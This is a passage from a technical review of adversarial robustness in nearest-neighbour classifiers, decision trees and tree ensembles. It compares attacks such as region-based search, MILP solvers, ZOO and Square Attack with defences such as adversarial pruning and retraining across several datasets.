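Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that the robustness radius of 1-NN shrinks to zero with more data, while Hagai and Weiss prove that it grows to half the distance between the classes. Both theorems are correct, but they make different assumptions about the data. The first requires both labels to be possible around the same input, while the second requires a gap between the classes, so that each region has only one possible label. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also prove that nearest neighbours are robust well inside regions where the label is certain, which agrees with Hagai and Weiss.

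Hagai and Weiss argue that separation is the right assumption for images. Researchers choose the budget so that no allowed change alters what an image shows. If that is true for every image, images from different classes can't lie within the budget of each other. This is reasonable for clear photographs, but it doesn't account for labelling errors. One mislabelled image in the training set creates a region where 1-NN gives wrong answers, and in the example on the line, two correctly labelled but badly placed points halved the radius. Overlap seems the better assumption for network traffic, where an attack record and a normal one can have the same features.

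Even with a gap, the guarantee depends on having enough data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell worked out how much, treating each class as a low-dimensional surface in the space of all images. If the best boundary is a distance R from each class, 1-NN resists every change up to ε when each point on a surface has a stored point of its class within 2(R − ε). A method that is only guaranteed to be right within R of each training point needs one within R − ε. Halving the distance can increase the number of points needed by a factor that grows exponentially with the dimension of the surfaces, so by this measure 1-NN needs far less data than adversarial training.

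They tested this on two parallel planes a distance of 2 apart, with 450 training points. As they added dimensions around the planes, BIM found adversarial examples with ever smaller perturbations for a PGD-trained network, even when the network had 6,498 training points. 1-NN made no errors with 450 points. The comparison somewhat favours 1-NN, because the theory treats a trained network as if it could behave in any way away from its training points, and these planes are sampled much more evenly than real data.

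The two classifiers were more evenly matched on MNIST. With a budget of 0.5, BIM examples made on a PGD-trained network reduced that network's accuracy to 0%, but a nearest-neighbour classifier got 78% of them right. An attack designed for nearest-neighbour classifiers fooled them but not the network. Neither result measures how robust the more accurate classifier is, because the examples were designed to fool the other one.

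Kernel machines, a related method, have more recently done well on small images. They compare an input with all the stored examples and weight them by similarity, much like the smooth surrogate for 1-NN, but they also learn the weights. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), one such model beat adversarially trained networks under L-infinity attack on Fashion-MNIST and two sets of handwritten characters, and another matched two small adversarially trained networks under L2 attack.

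Photographs are harder for methods that compare raw pixels. Even with 10,000 stored images for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, 1-NN misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered test images. The nearest stored image to each of these belongs to the wrong class, so the half-margin theorem gives no guarantee for them, however wide the gap between the classes.

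## One test across nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests

The experiments on nearest neighbours and random forests described so far used different data, attacks and measures, so they can't show whether retraining suits one kind of classifier better than the other. Yang and colleagues tested 1-NN, 3-NN, single decision trees and random forests on the same nine datasets, using an attack designed for classifiers without a gradient. They tried both retraining, which adds training points, and a method that deletes them. Deleting points moved adversarial examples much further away than retraining did, but often made the classifiers much less accurate. Retraining usually harmed the nearest-neighbour classifiers and usually helped the trees a little.

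### The region-based attack

The regions in which these classifiers give one fixed label are convex with flat sides, so a set of linear inequalities describes each one. The region-based attack takes every region whose label differs from the one the classifier gives to the input x, finds the point in it closest to x, and keeps the closest of these points. In the L-infinity norm, the search within one region is a linear program:

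> minimise t subject to: z is in the region, and −t ≤ zⱼ − xⱼ ≤ t for every feature j

For a single tree, the regions are boxes, and you can do the search by hand. Suppose a tree gives label B if the first feature is at most 0.2, or if the first is above 0.6 and the second is at most 0.3. Everything else is A, including the input (0.5, 0.5). The attacker must lower the first feature by 0.3 to reach the first B box. Reaching the other box requires raising the first feature by just over 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.2, so the largest single change is 0.2. This is less than 0.3, so the robustness radius is 0.2.

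The attack is exact if it searches every region. This is practical for 1-NN and single trees, but forests and 3-NN have too many regions. A 3-NN classifier can have one for every group of three stored points, and 2,000 points form 1.3 billion such groups.

For 3-NN and forests, Yang and colleagues therefore used an approximate version. It picks the training points closest to the input that have a different label, and searches only the regions that contain them, up to 50 for 3-NN and 100 for forests. Their argument that each of these regions must yield an adversarial example isn't quite right, because a forest can mislabel its own training points. The attack therefore also has to check the region's predicted label. The search can also miss a closer region that contains no training point.

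On undefended 1-NN classifiers, the exact attack beat three older attacks on every dataset. The best of the three overstated the average radius by 21% to 176%, depending on the dataset. The approximate version did nearly as well as the exact one on 1-NN, and it beat the older attacks on 3-NN on every dataset. It did less well on forests, where an attack that only queries the predicted labels found smaller changes on three of the nine datasets and tied on a fourth.

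### Adversarial pruning

Adversarial pruning deletes as few training points as possible so that any two remaining points with different labels are at least 2r apart, then trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. *Adversarial Pruning* by Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) uses the same name for a different method, which removes parts of neural networks.

To find the points to delete, the method draws a graph with one vertex per training point and an edge between any two points that have different labels and are too close together. It must delete at least one endpoint of every edge, and the smallest set of points that does this is called a minimum vertex cover. With two classes, every edge joins one class to the other, so a fast algorithm can derive the cover from a maximum matching, the largest set of edges that share no vertex. With three or more classes, the problem is NP-hard, but a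 greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary.

For example, suppose a 1-NN classifier stores five points on a line, and r is 0.1, so that opposite labels must be at least 0.2 apart:

| Position | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A | A | B | A | B |
| Radius before pruning | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Radius after pruning | 0.60 | 0.40 | deleted | 0.20 | 0.20 |

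The points at 0.3 and 0.4 are too close together, as are those at 0.4 and 0.5. Both pairs include the B point at 0.4, so deleting it is enough. The classifier then labels everything below 0.7 as A, and every remaining point has a radius of at least 0.2. But the classifier will mislabel any new class B input at 0.4.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's earlier deletion method for 1-NN is similar but keeps some extra points whose labels seem reliable. In the new tests, pruning matched it on four datasets and did better on the other five.

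### The defence score

Yang and colleagues rate each defence by how much further an attacker has to move the input:

> defence score = average distance to an adversarial example after the defence ÷ average distance before it

A score above 1 means the defence helped. Each average covers 100 test inputs that the classifier being tested labels correctly. If the five positions in the example also serve as the test inputs, the average distance is 0.12 before pruning. After pruning, it is 0.35 over the four inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. The defence score is 2.9, although accuracy has fallen from 100% to 80%.

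### Results on nine datasets

All the datasets have two classes and between 483 and 13,007 training points, with features scaled to between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues reduced the images to 25 features, each a weighted combination of pixels, so these distances can't be compared with budgets for raw pixels. They limited trees and forests to a depth of five.

For retraining, they attacked each training point once, added the adversarial examples that lay at most 0.3 away, and trained again. For pruning, they set r to 0.3. They then attacked each new classifier afresh. These are the defence scores:

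| Dataset | 1-NN, retrained | 1-NN, pruned | 3-NN, retrained | 3-NN, pruned | Tree, retrained | Tree, pruned | Forest, retrained | Forest, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.64 | 1.65 | 0.68 | 1.20 | 2.36 | 2.37 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Breast cancer | 0.82 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 1.19 | 0.87 | 1.26 |
| Forest cover type | 0.61 | 4.38 | 0.88 | 3.31 | 1.47 | 4.51 | 1.02 | 2.13 |
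| Diabetes | 0.83 | 4.69 | 0.87 | 2.97 | 0.93 | 2.22 | 1.19 | 2.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts and shirts | 0.90 | 2.59 | 0.88 | 1.75 | 1.33 | 2.57 | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dresses and sandals | 0.83 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.97 | 2.06 | 0.99 | 1.41 |
| Fourclass | 0.93 | 3.09 | 0.89 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 3.04 | 1.03 | 3.59 |
| Halfmoon | 1.05 | 2.78 | 0.93 | 1.92 | 1.54 | 2.58 | 1.04 | 1.82 |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 0.88 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.26 |
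| Median | 0.83 | 2.59 | 0.88 | 1.75 | 1.11 | 2.37 | 1.03 | 1.77 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that retraining usually scores below 1, meaning it is worse than no defence. This is true for nearest neighbours, where 16 of the 18 scores are below 1, but not for trees and forests, where 12 of the 18 are above 1 (six for each).

The nearest-neighbour classifier probably does worse because the added points of one class land among those of the other, as in the earlier two-point example. A tree of depth five has at most 32 leaves, so it can't give every added point its own region, which may protect it from this effect.

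The gains for forests are too small to mean much. Five of the six are between 2% and 7%, measured on 100 inputs, and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs. Some single trees gained more. On the credit data, retraining raised a tree's average distance from 0.070 to about 0.165.

Pruning beat retraining in 35 of the 36 comparisons. The exception was the forest on the credit data, where neither method made much difference. Robust splitting, which changes how trees choose their splits, did about as well as pruning on trees and forests.

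### What pruning costs in accuracy

Pruning discards real data, and in most cases accuracy on unaltered inputs fell. These are the accuracies before and after pruning with r = 0.3, on 200 test inputs per dataset:

| Dataset | Training points kept | 1-NN | Tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 93% | 80.5% → 82.0% | 85.5% → 83.5% | 84.5% → 84.0% |
| Breast cancer | 98% | 95.0% → 95.0% | 93.0% → 96.5% | 97.0% → 96.5% |
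| Forest cover type | 71% | 72.5% → 68.5% | 71.5% → 68.0% | 75.0% → 68.0% |
| Diabetes | 67% | 69.5% → 66.0% | 71.5% → 67.0% | 75.5% → 66.0% |
| T-shirts and shirts | 61% | 80.0% → 76.5% | 80.5% → 77.0% | 79.0% → 75.5% |
| Dresses and sandals | 87% | 100% → 98.0% | 99.5% → 94.0% | 100% → 92.5% |
| Fourclass | 68% | 100% → 75.0% | 90.0% → 68.0% | 98.0% → 66.5% |
| Halfmoon | 57% | 92.0% → 84.0% | 95.0% → 67.0% | 93.0% → 75.5% |
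| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 86% | 97.5% → 96.5% | 97.5% → 95.5% | 97.0% → 94.5% |

Pruning lowers accuracy by an average of 5.1 points for 1-NN, 7.5 for trees and 8.9 for forests. The paper doesn't report the equivalent figures for the retrained classifiers, so it is unclear how much of pruning's lead came from accepting lower accuracy.

The highest defence scores need the most caution because they came with a loss of accuracy. Pruning gave 1-NN a score of 4.69 on the diabetes data, but its accuracy fell to 66.0%, which is no better than giving every input the same label. 3-NN did exactly that, with the same accuracy, when Yang and colleagues raised r to 0.5 on the same data. The highest score for a forest was 3.59, on Fourclass, where accuracy fell by 31.5 points.

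This can happen because deleting one class entirely always satisfies the separation rule. A classifier that gives only one label has no adversarial examples in the sense used here. The defence score favours classifiers that come closer to giving only one label, because it leaves out the inputs they now get wrong. Robust accuracy would be a fairer measure because it counts those inputs as failures.

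Some of the gains, though, came with little or no loss of accuracy. On the breast cancer data, pruning deleted ten of 483 points and increased the average distance for 1-NN by 41% without reducing accuracy. On MNIST 1s and 7s, the distance rose by 39% and accuracy fell by one percentage point.

### One budget and one round

Setting r to 0.3 requires examples with opposite labels to be at least 0.6 apart, when each feature ranges only from 0 to 1. With r = 0.1, pruning usually reduced accuracy less but also improved robustness much less. For forests, it scored above 1 on four datasets, below 1 on four and exactly 1 on the other. Retraining did slightly better, scoring above 1 on six, but the comparison is loose because Yang and colleagues tested retraining only at 0.3.

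The region-based attack returns the nearest point with another label, however small the change. For 1-NN on the diabetes data, that point was on average only 0.035 away from the test input, so most of the examples added for retraining were probably changed by much less than the limit of 0.3. Carlini-Wagner examples have the same drawback for training.

The test also used only one round of attack and retraining. In the two-point example, a second round recovered part of the lost radius, so repeated rounds might change these scores too. The scores are therefore evidence only about one-off augmentation and can't be generalised to all adversarial training.

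### How far to trust the forest scores

An approximate attack overstates distances, and the error doesn't cancel when one distance is divided by another. Zhang and colleagues, who attack tree ensembles by searching over combinations of leaves, ran the approximate region-based attack and an exact solver on boosted trees. They did this for ordinary models and for models trained to be robust. From their average L-infinity distances, one can calculate the defence score that each method would give:

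| Data | Method | Ordinary model | Robust model | Defence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Approximate attack | 0.113 | 0.138 | 1.2 |
| Diabetes | Exact solver | 0.056 | 0.112 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | Approximate attack | 0.983 | 0.690 | 0.7 |
| MNIST | Exact solver | 0.014 | 0.270 | 19 |

On MNIST, the approximate attack would have made a very effective defence look harmful. This is an extreme case, because these models used all 784 pixels, whereas Yang and colleagues had reduced their images to 25 features. The diabetes data are closer to their other experiments, and on them the approximate attack missed most of the improvement.

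The error may also favour pruning over retraining. The approximate attack searches only regions that contain training points. If it uses the altered training set, pruning leaves fewer regions to search near the boundary, while retraining adds more. The attack would then test a retrained forest more thoroughly, and a pruned one could look more robust than it is.

An exact test on forests was probably feasible. Yang and colleagues had ruled it out as too slow, but Zhang and colleagues ran an exact solver on forests of 4 to 1,000 trees, and it took at most 72 seconds per input on average. Zhang and colleagues' own attack starts from any adversarial example and moves closer to the original input by changing the leaf of one tree at a time. On forests, it came within 17% of the exact L-infinity distance in less than a tenth of a second.

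The 3-NN scores have the same weakness. *Adversarial Examples for K-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, 2021) later found smaller adversarial changes than earlier attacks had on a variety of datasets. The scores for single trees are more reliable because the final attack on them was exact. Retraining those trees still scored above 1 on six datasets, but pruning did better than retraining on all nine.

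### The best possible robust classifier

*Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression* (2025) calls research on the robustness of such methods "relatively sparse", but pruning has some theoretical support. The Bayes optimal classifier may not be robust, so Yang and colleagues define the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest possible accuracy when an attacker can change inputs by up to r.

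To construct the r-optimal classifier, one picks a set of inputs for each label, keeping the sets at least 2r apart and maximizing the probability that an input falls in the set for its true label. The classifier then gives each set's label to everything within r of it. Pruning solves the same problem on the training set, counting points instead of measuring probability. When r is zero, the r-optimal classifier is the Bayes optimal one.

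Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, show that the Bayes optimal classifier can be far less robust than another classifier. In their example, the two labels are equally common overall, but the more likely label keeps switching over distances shorter than the attack radius r. The Bayes optimal classifier follows every switch, so an attacker can always change its prediction, and its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a robust accuracy of 50%.

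They then prove that nearest neighbours trained on pruned data approach the r-optimal classifier as the data grow. For a budget slightly below r, robust accuracy gets as close as desired to the best possible at r. This holds for any k that grows more slowly than the number of points, including k = 1. The earlier theorem of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri needed a very large k because it covered unpruned training data and convergence to the Bayes optimal classifier. Pruning removes the stray points that a large k would otherwise be needed to outvote.

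Well-separated classes don't guarantee robustness for every method. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give an example with histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and take a majority vote in each. Suppose class A lies between 0 and 0.25, class B lies between 0.5 and 1, and each makes up half the data. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never contains a training point, so it gets a default label, here B. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can push every A input above 0.15, or 20% of all inputs, into that cell, however much training data the classifier has.

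In a small experiment on noise-free Halfmoon data, the robust accuracy of 1-NN approached 100% as the training set grew, while a histogram classifier's approached 50%. With noisy data and pruning, 1-NN approached 80% and the histogram classifier approached 70%.

Even the r-optimal classifier can't avoid some loss when classes overlap. In their work on polynomial classifiers, Zhang and colleagues calculated how this loss grows in the worst case with the length r of an L2 attack, assuming the label probability changes at a limited rate. If the share of inputs whose probability is within t of one half is proportional to t, the loss is proportional to r. If that share is proportional to √t, more inputs are nearly ambiguous and the loss grows like r^0.75, which is larger for small r.

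Using a single robustness radius r for the whole dataset is questionable. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) points out that a large r reduces accuracy where classes are close together, while a small r gives less robustness than is possible where they are far apart. The paper's alternative keeps the Bayes optimal label wherever data occur and gives every other point the label of the nearest point where data occur. The radius then adapts to the local gap between classes, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

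Without pruning, k-nearest neighbours approaches this classifier if k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of training points but more slowly than the number itself. The largest training set in the nine-dataset test has 13,007 points, and the logarithm of that is only about 9.5. But the theorem doesn't determine how large k must be for a given dataset, and where the classes nearly touch, the guarantee covers only smaller changes.

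None of these convergence theorems covers ordinary decision trees or random forests. The theorems apply to classifiers that weight the training points by position alone, whereas a tree also uses the labels to choose its splits. For trees, the evidence for pruning is therefore only experimental.

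## Retraining tree ensembles on attacks that need no gradient

In the nine-dataset test, one round of retraining usually helped trees and forests only a little. Two other studies retrained tree ensembles using attacks that need no gradient. Kantchelian and colleagues renewed the adversarial examples up to 1,000 times while training boosted trees. Their attacker then had to alter many more pixels to fool the model, but smaller changes were enough when measured by the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. Rajhans and Khawarey added adversarial examples only once. Three of their four models became more robust to the attack used in retraining, and one became slightly less robust.

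### Why the nearest adversarial example is hard to find

An attacker can attack a single tree by checking its leaves one by one. For an ensemble, the attacker must pick a leaf from every tree so that a single input can reach all of them. For example, no input can reach both a leaf that requires a pixel below 0.3 and a leaf that requires the same pixel above 0.6.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that attacking a tree ensemble is hard in general by showing that such an attack can solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. The task in 3-SAT is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". A tree of depth three can represent one clause, outputting 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For 100 clauses, the ensemble has 100 trees and labels an input B only if their outputs add up to 100. An attack that finds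 an input labelled B has therefore solved the 3-SAT problem.

A method that quickly found an evasion for every tree ensemble would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and no such method is known. Running the ensemble on a proposed evasion is enough to check it, so deciding whether an evasion exists is NP-complete. But NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and many real ensembles are much easier to attack.

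### The exact attack

The exact attack uses a mixed-integer program, which minimises a quantity under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose an ensemble consists of one tree with four leaves, and a positive value means label B:

| Leaf | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ < 0.5 and x₂ < 0.9 | −1 |
| 2 | x₁ < 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.9 | +1 |
| 3 | x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ < 0.3 | −1 |
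| 4 | x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.3 | +2 |

The input is (0.4, 0.1), which falls in leaf 1 and gets label A. The program has a variable for each of the two features and a 0-or-1 variable for each test:

- p₁ is 1 if x₁ < 0.5.
- p₂ is 1 if x₂ < 0.9.
- p₃ is 1 if x₂ < 0.3. Any number below 0.3 is also below 0.9, so p₃ ≤ p₂.

Each leaf also has a 0-or-1 variable, which is 1 only if the input reaches that leaf. For leaf 2, this requires ℓ₂ ≤ p₁ and ℓ₂ ≤ 1 − p₂. The last constraint makes the model give the wrong label:

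> −ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ − ℓ₃ + 2ℓ₄ ≥ 0

With more trees, this sum includes every tree's leaves. The solver then searches for the smallest change to the input that satisfies every constraint.

In the example, the attacker can raise x₂ to 0.9 and reach leaf 2, or raise x₁ to 0.5 and x₂ to 0.3 and reach leaf 4. The L0 attack picks leaf 2 because that changes only one feature. Leaf 4 is much closer in the other norms, at a distance of 0.3 in L1, 0.22 in L2 and 0.2 in L-infinity, while leaf 2 is 0.8 away in all three.

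Kantchelian and colleagues attacked a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth four. By their formula, the optimization program for this attack has at most about 32,600 variables and 111,600 constraints. Solving it took from a few seconds to 30 minutes per digit.

This is still the most common way to check the robustness of tree ensembles, according to *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024). They attacked 10,000 inputs from each of ten datasets. For XGBoost models with 50 trees, this took between 8 minutes and 3.7 hours per dataset. Random forests were harder to attack, even though they had at most 25 trees. The attack finished in 2.7 to 5.8 hours on four datasets and hit a six-hour limit on the other six.

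### A faster attack for making training examples

Kantchelian and colleagues needed millions of adversarial examples for training, so they also developed an approximate attack. It changes one pixel at a time, always making the change that moves the ensemble's total furthest towards the wrong label, until it reaches the limit on changed pixels.

Symbolic prediction speeds up the search for the best change, which would otherwise require trying many values for each pixel and rerunning the ensemble every time. It runs the input through the trees with one pixel's value left unknown. The trees' thresholds for that pixel divide its range into intervals, and the sum of the trees' outputs is constant within each interval, so the attack only has to compare a few sums.

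In the one-tree example, leaving x₁ unknown gives a total of −1 on both sides of 0.5, because x₂ is still 0.1. Leaving x₂ unknown gives −1 below 0.9 and +1 above it. The attack therefore raises x₂ to 0.9, which is the best change under L0. It can't find the route to leaf 4, because that takes two changes and neither raises the total by itself.

An early version of the attack tried a fixed list of step sizes but used a similar shortcut, checking only thresholds on the paths the input takes through the trees. For 1,000 trees of depth four and 784 pixels, this shortcut reduces the work roughly 190-fold, ignoring constants. The attack took less than a second per digit.

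### Renewing the examples during training

In the first version of their paper, Kantchelian and colleagues retrained the whole model 60 times. In each round, they attacked all 11,876 training digits, changing up to 10 pixels in each, and added the results to the training set with their true labels. They kept the examples from earlier rounds, so by the end they had added more than 700,000.

Before retraining, an attacker had to change a median of 8 pixels to fool the model. The first few rounds of retraining made the model easier to fool, but after 60 rounds the median was 30 pixels. The retrained models also tended to make slightly fewer errors on unaltered digits.

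The version published in 2016 replaced the 60 retrainings with adversarial boosting, which renews the examples while the model is being built:

1. Attack the current ensemble using every training digit, changing up to 28 of the 784 pixels.
2. Combine the original digits with the new adversarial examples, all with their true labels.
3. Fit the next tree to this combined set, and add it to the ensemble.
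4. Discard the adversarial examples and start again.

Across 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million adversarial examples, but never on more than 24,000 digits at once. This is close to in-loop training of a neural network, except that new trees can outweigh earlier trees' mistakes but not remove them.

Keeping the error rate acceptable required raising the trees' maximum depth from four to six. The final model was slightly more accurate on unaltered digits than the original. Fooling it also took larger changes, measured in the L0 norm, than fooling a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which had been the most robust of the seven models compared.

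The size of this L0 gain is somewhat uncertain. The solver found the exact smallest change for the original model, but it was still searching after a day for the hardened model, so Kantchelian and colleagues used the best solution it found in an hour. That solution is only an upper bound, and the true smallest change may involve fewer pixels. The support vector machine's distance was also an upper bound. The increase from 8 to 30 pixels in the first version is better evidence because they solved the L0 problem exactly there, although this took up to several hours per digit for the later models.

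### More robust in one norm, less robust in three

Both versions of the paper also report that the hardened model was significantly less robust than the original in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. The distances appear only in box plots, so the exact drop in robustness is unclear. The upper bounds are less of a problem here, because if the solver finds a smaller successful change for the hardened model than the exact minimum for the original, the hardened model is easier to fool.

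*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* cites these losses and calls the method "not very effective". The two papers differ in emphasis, since Kantchelian and colleagues report the same losses. But their conclusion says that adversarial boosting produces models that are hard to evade, without limiting this claim to L0 attacks. An attacker who can make tiny changes to every pixel could fool the hardened model more easily than the original.

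A likely reason is that the L0 norm ignores how far each pixel moves. Moving a pixel from 0.29 to 0.30 costs as much as moving it from 0 to 1, so L0 training gives the model no reason to keep its thresholds away from the pixel values in real images. For illustration, suppose that fooling the original model takes changes of 0.10 to 8 pixels, while fooling the hardened model takes changes of 0.01 to 30 pixels:

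| Norm | Original model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 8 | 30 |
| L1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| L2 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| L-infinity | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The deeper trees may have made this worse. A tree of depth six can have 64 leaves instead of 16, so there are more thresholds that a small change might cross.

### ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump on trees

Rajhans and Khawarey used the L-infinity norm, with a budget of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. They summarise each test in a robustness index, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the maximum:

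> robustness index = (area under the accuracy curve from 0 to 0.3) ÷ 0.3

If accuracy is 98% with no attack, 50% at a budget of 0.15 and 20% at 0.30, and falls in straight lines between these points, the index is 0.545. Curves with different shapes can have the same index. A model with 50% accuracy at every budget gets 0.5, and so does one whose accuracy drops from 100% to zero halfway through the budget range.

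Random forests and XGBoost models were attacked with ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump. ZOO estimates the gradient by finite differences. It changes one feature slightly and divides the resulting change in the loss by the change in the feature. HopSkipJump needs only the predicted labels. It finds a point on the decision boundary by binary search, then checks the labels of random points nearby to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

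ZOO fails on XGBoost for the same reason FGSM fails on the one-split tree in the first section. A small change to the input usually leaves the loss the same, so the estimated gradient is zero and ZOO has no direction to follow. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps any that raise the loss, so it can cross a threshold in one step.

These are the robustness indexes on phishing URLs and three sets of network traffic, where lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

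| Data | Classifier | Unaltered accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
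| HIKARI-2021 | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

Square Attack was the strongest attack in every row, although it had fewer queries than ZOO. On the phishing data, it used 150 queries per input at each budget, while ZOO used 980. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost was stable when Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the comparison with five random seeds. It averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

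Giving ZOO more queries didn't help on the phishing data. The index for XGBoost stayed at 0.920 when the number of steps rose from 20 to 200. The size of the trial change, which stayed fixed in these tests, may matter more. A larger trial change would cross more thresholds, so more of the estimated gradients would be nonzero.

ZOO did better on forests. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to the forests' smoother boundaries. A forest's output is still constant within each region, but these forests had deeper trees than the XGBoost models (a maximum depth of 12 instead of 6 on two of the datasets). They probably had more thresholds close to each input, so even a small trial change would sometimes cross one.

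HopSkipJump avoids ZOO's problem but can still miss many adversarial examples. Against the UNSW-NB15 forest it gave an index of 0.844, compared with 0.184 for Square Attack. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that boundary search becomes harder as the number of features grows. This fits the result for NF-ToN-IoT, which has only 10 features, because the two attacks gave similar indices there. But the indices were even closer for the phishing forest, which has 48 features, so there must be other causes too.

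Even the Square Attack figures are upper bounds on robustness, since 150 random tries can easily miss an adversarial example. An exact check was probably practical for the XGBoost models. Cascioli and colleagues needed between 0.05 and 1.3 seconds per input to check models with 50 trees. The XGBoost models here had 100 or 200 trees and would take longer to check, but there were only 300 test inputs.

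### PGD with steps that were too short

Rajhans and Khawarey also attacked a neural network, and PGD seemed weaker than FGSM. This is surprising because PGD can take many steps where FGSM takes one. In their earlier paper, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), the network's accuracy on phishing URLs at a budget of 0.3 was about 72% under PGD but 30% under FGSM.

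The cause is the same step-size mistake as in the section on PGD. PGD's ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.10, while FGSM moved each feature by the full 0.30. PGD therefore left part of the budget unused at the six of ten tested budgets that were above 0.10.

Rajhans and Khawarey give a different explanation, but both parts of it are wrong. They write that PGD can use its full budget at 0.30 because ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.30, but they add up to 0.10. They also write that the problem lies at small budgets, where projection stops PGD from reaching the edge. At a budget of 0.033, however, four steps in the same direction would go past the edge, and projection would put the input exactly on it.

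Their own experiment with different step sizes supports the simpler explanation. These are the results on UNSW-NB15, always with ten steps:

| Attack | Total length of the steps | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | The full budget | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

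PGD overtakes FGSM once its steps add up to more than 0.30. If projection were the problem, longer steps would make PGD weaker, because they go past the edge of the budget more often. Rajhans and Khawarey recommend setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. That is better than a fixed 0.01, but PGD then reaches the edge only if every step goes in the same direction, so a somewhat longer step is safer.

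The short steps also affect the earlier paper's results on adversarial training, where FGSM examples with a budget of 0.05 made up 20% of each training batch. On UNSW-NB15, this raised the network's index under PGD from 0.73 to 0.92, even though its accuracy on unaltered records was only 73%. Robust accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy, because an attacker can always leave a record alone. Either the network classified altered records better than unaltered ones, as in label leaking, or the figures contain an error.

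### Retraining once on Square Attack examples

For the tree ensembles, Rajhans and Khawarey used one-off augmentation. They ran Square Attack with a budget of 0.3, added enough adversarial examples to enlarge the training set by 25%, and retrained each model. These are the robustness indexes under Square Attack:

| Data | Classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.372 | 0.755 |
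| Phishing | Forest | 0.769 | 0.720 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | About 0.30 | About 0.37 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Forest | 0.184 | 0.340 |

On the phishing data, the retrained XGBoost model was almost as robust as the forest had been before retraining. Its index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928, and its accuracy on unaltered URLs fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

The UNSW-NB15 forest also improved but was still weak. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to 32% at a budget of 0.167, but was only 7% at 0.3. Its index under HopSkipJump did not change. The XGBoost model on the same data improved under all three attacks, by 0.075 under Square Attack, 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump. Rajhans and Khawarey take this as a sign that retraining did more than teach the model to resist one attack, which is reasonable, although the gains are small.

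The phishing forest became less robust after retraining. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that the training budget of 0.3 may have been too large for a model that was already fairly robust, but they didn't test a smaller one. The drop may also be partly noise, because each index comes from a single run on 300 test inputs (120 for HopSkipJump) and the five-seed comparison did not include retraining. Before any retraining, the same forest had an index of 0.793 in the main comparison and 0.769 in the retraining experiment, a difference half as large as the drop. The gain for XGBoost on the same data is far too big to be noise.

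This gain may not matter against a real attacker. Rajhans and Khawarey describe the phishing features as having two or three possible values. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 feature is at most 0.5, so the attack can change such a feature by at most 0.15. A change of that size turns a 1 into 0.85, a value that no real web page has, and is too small to cross a split halfway between 0 and 1.

The successful attacks must therefore have crossed thresholds close to the real values, or changed features with more possible values, such as the number of dashes in the URL. In the first case, retraining may have worked by moving those thresholds further away. This would raise the index and leave the predictions for real pages unchanged, which fits the tiny loss of accuracy, but it would not make the detector harder for a real phisher to evade.

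### Renewing the examples or adding them once

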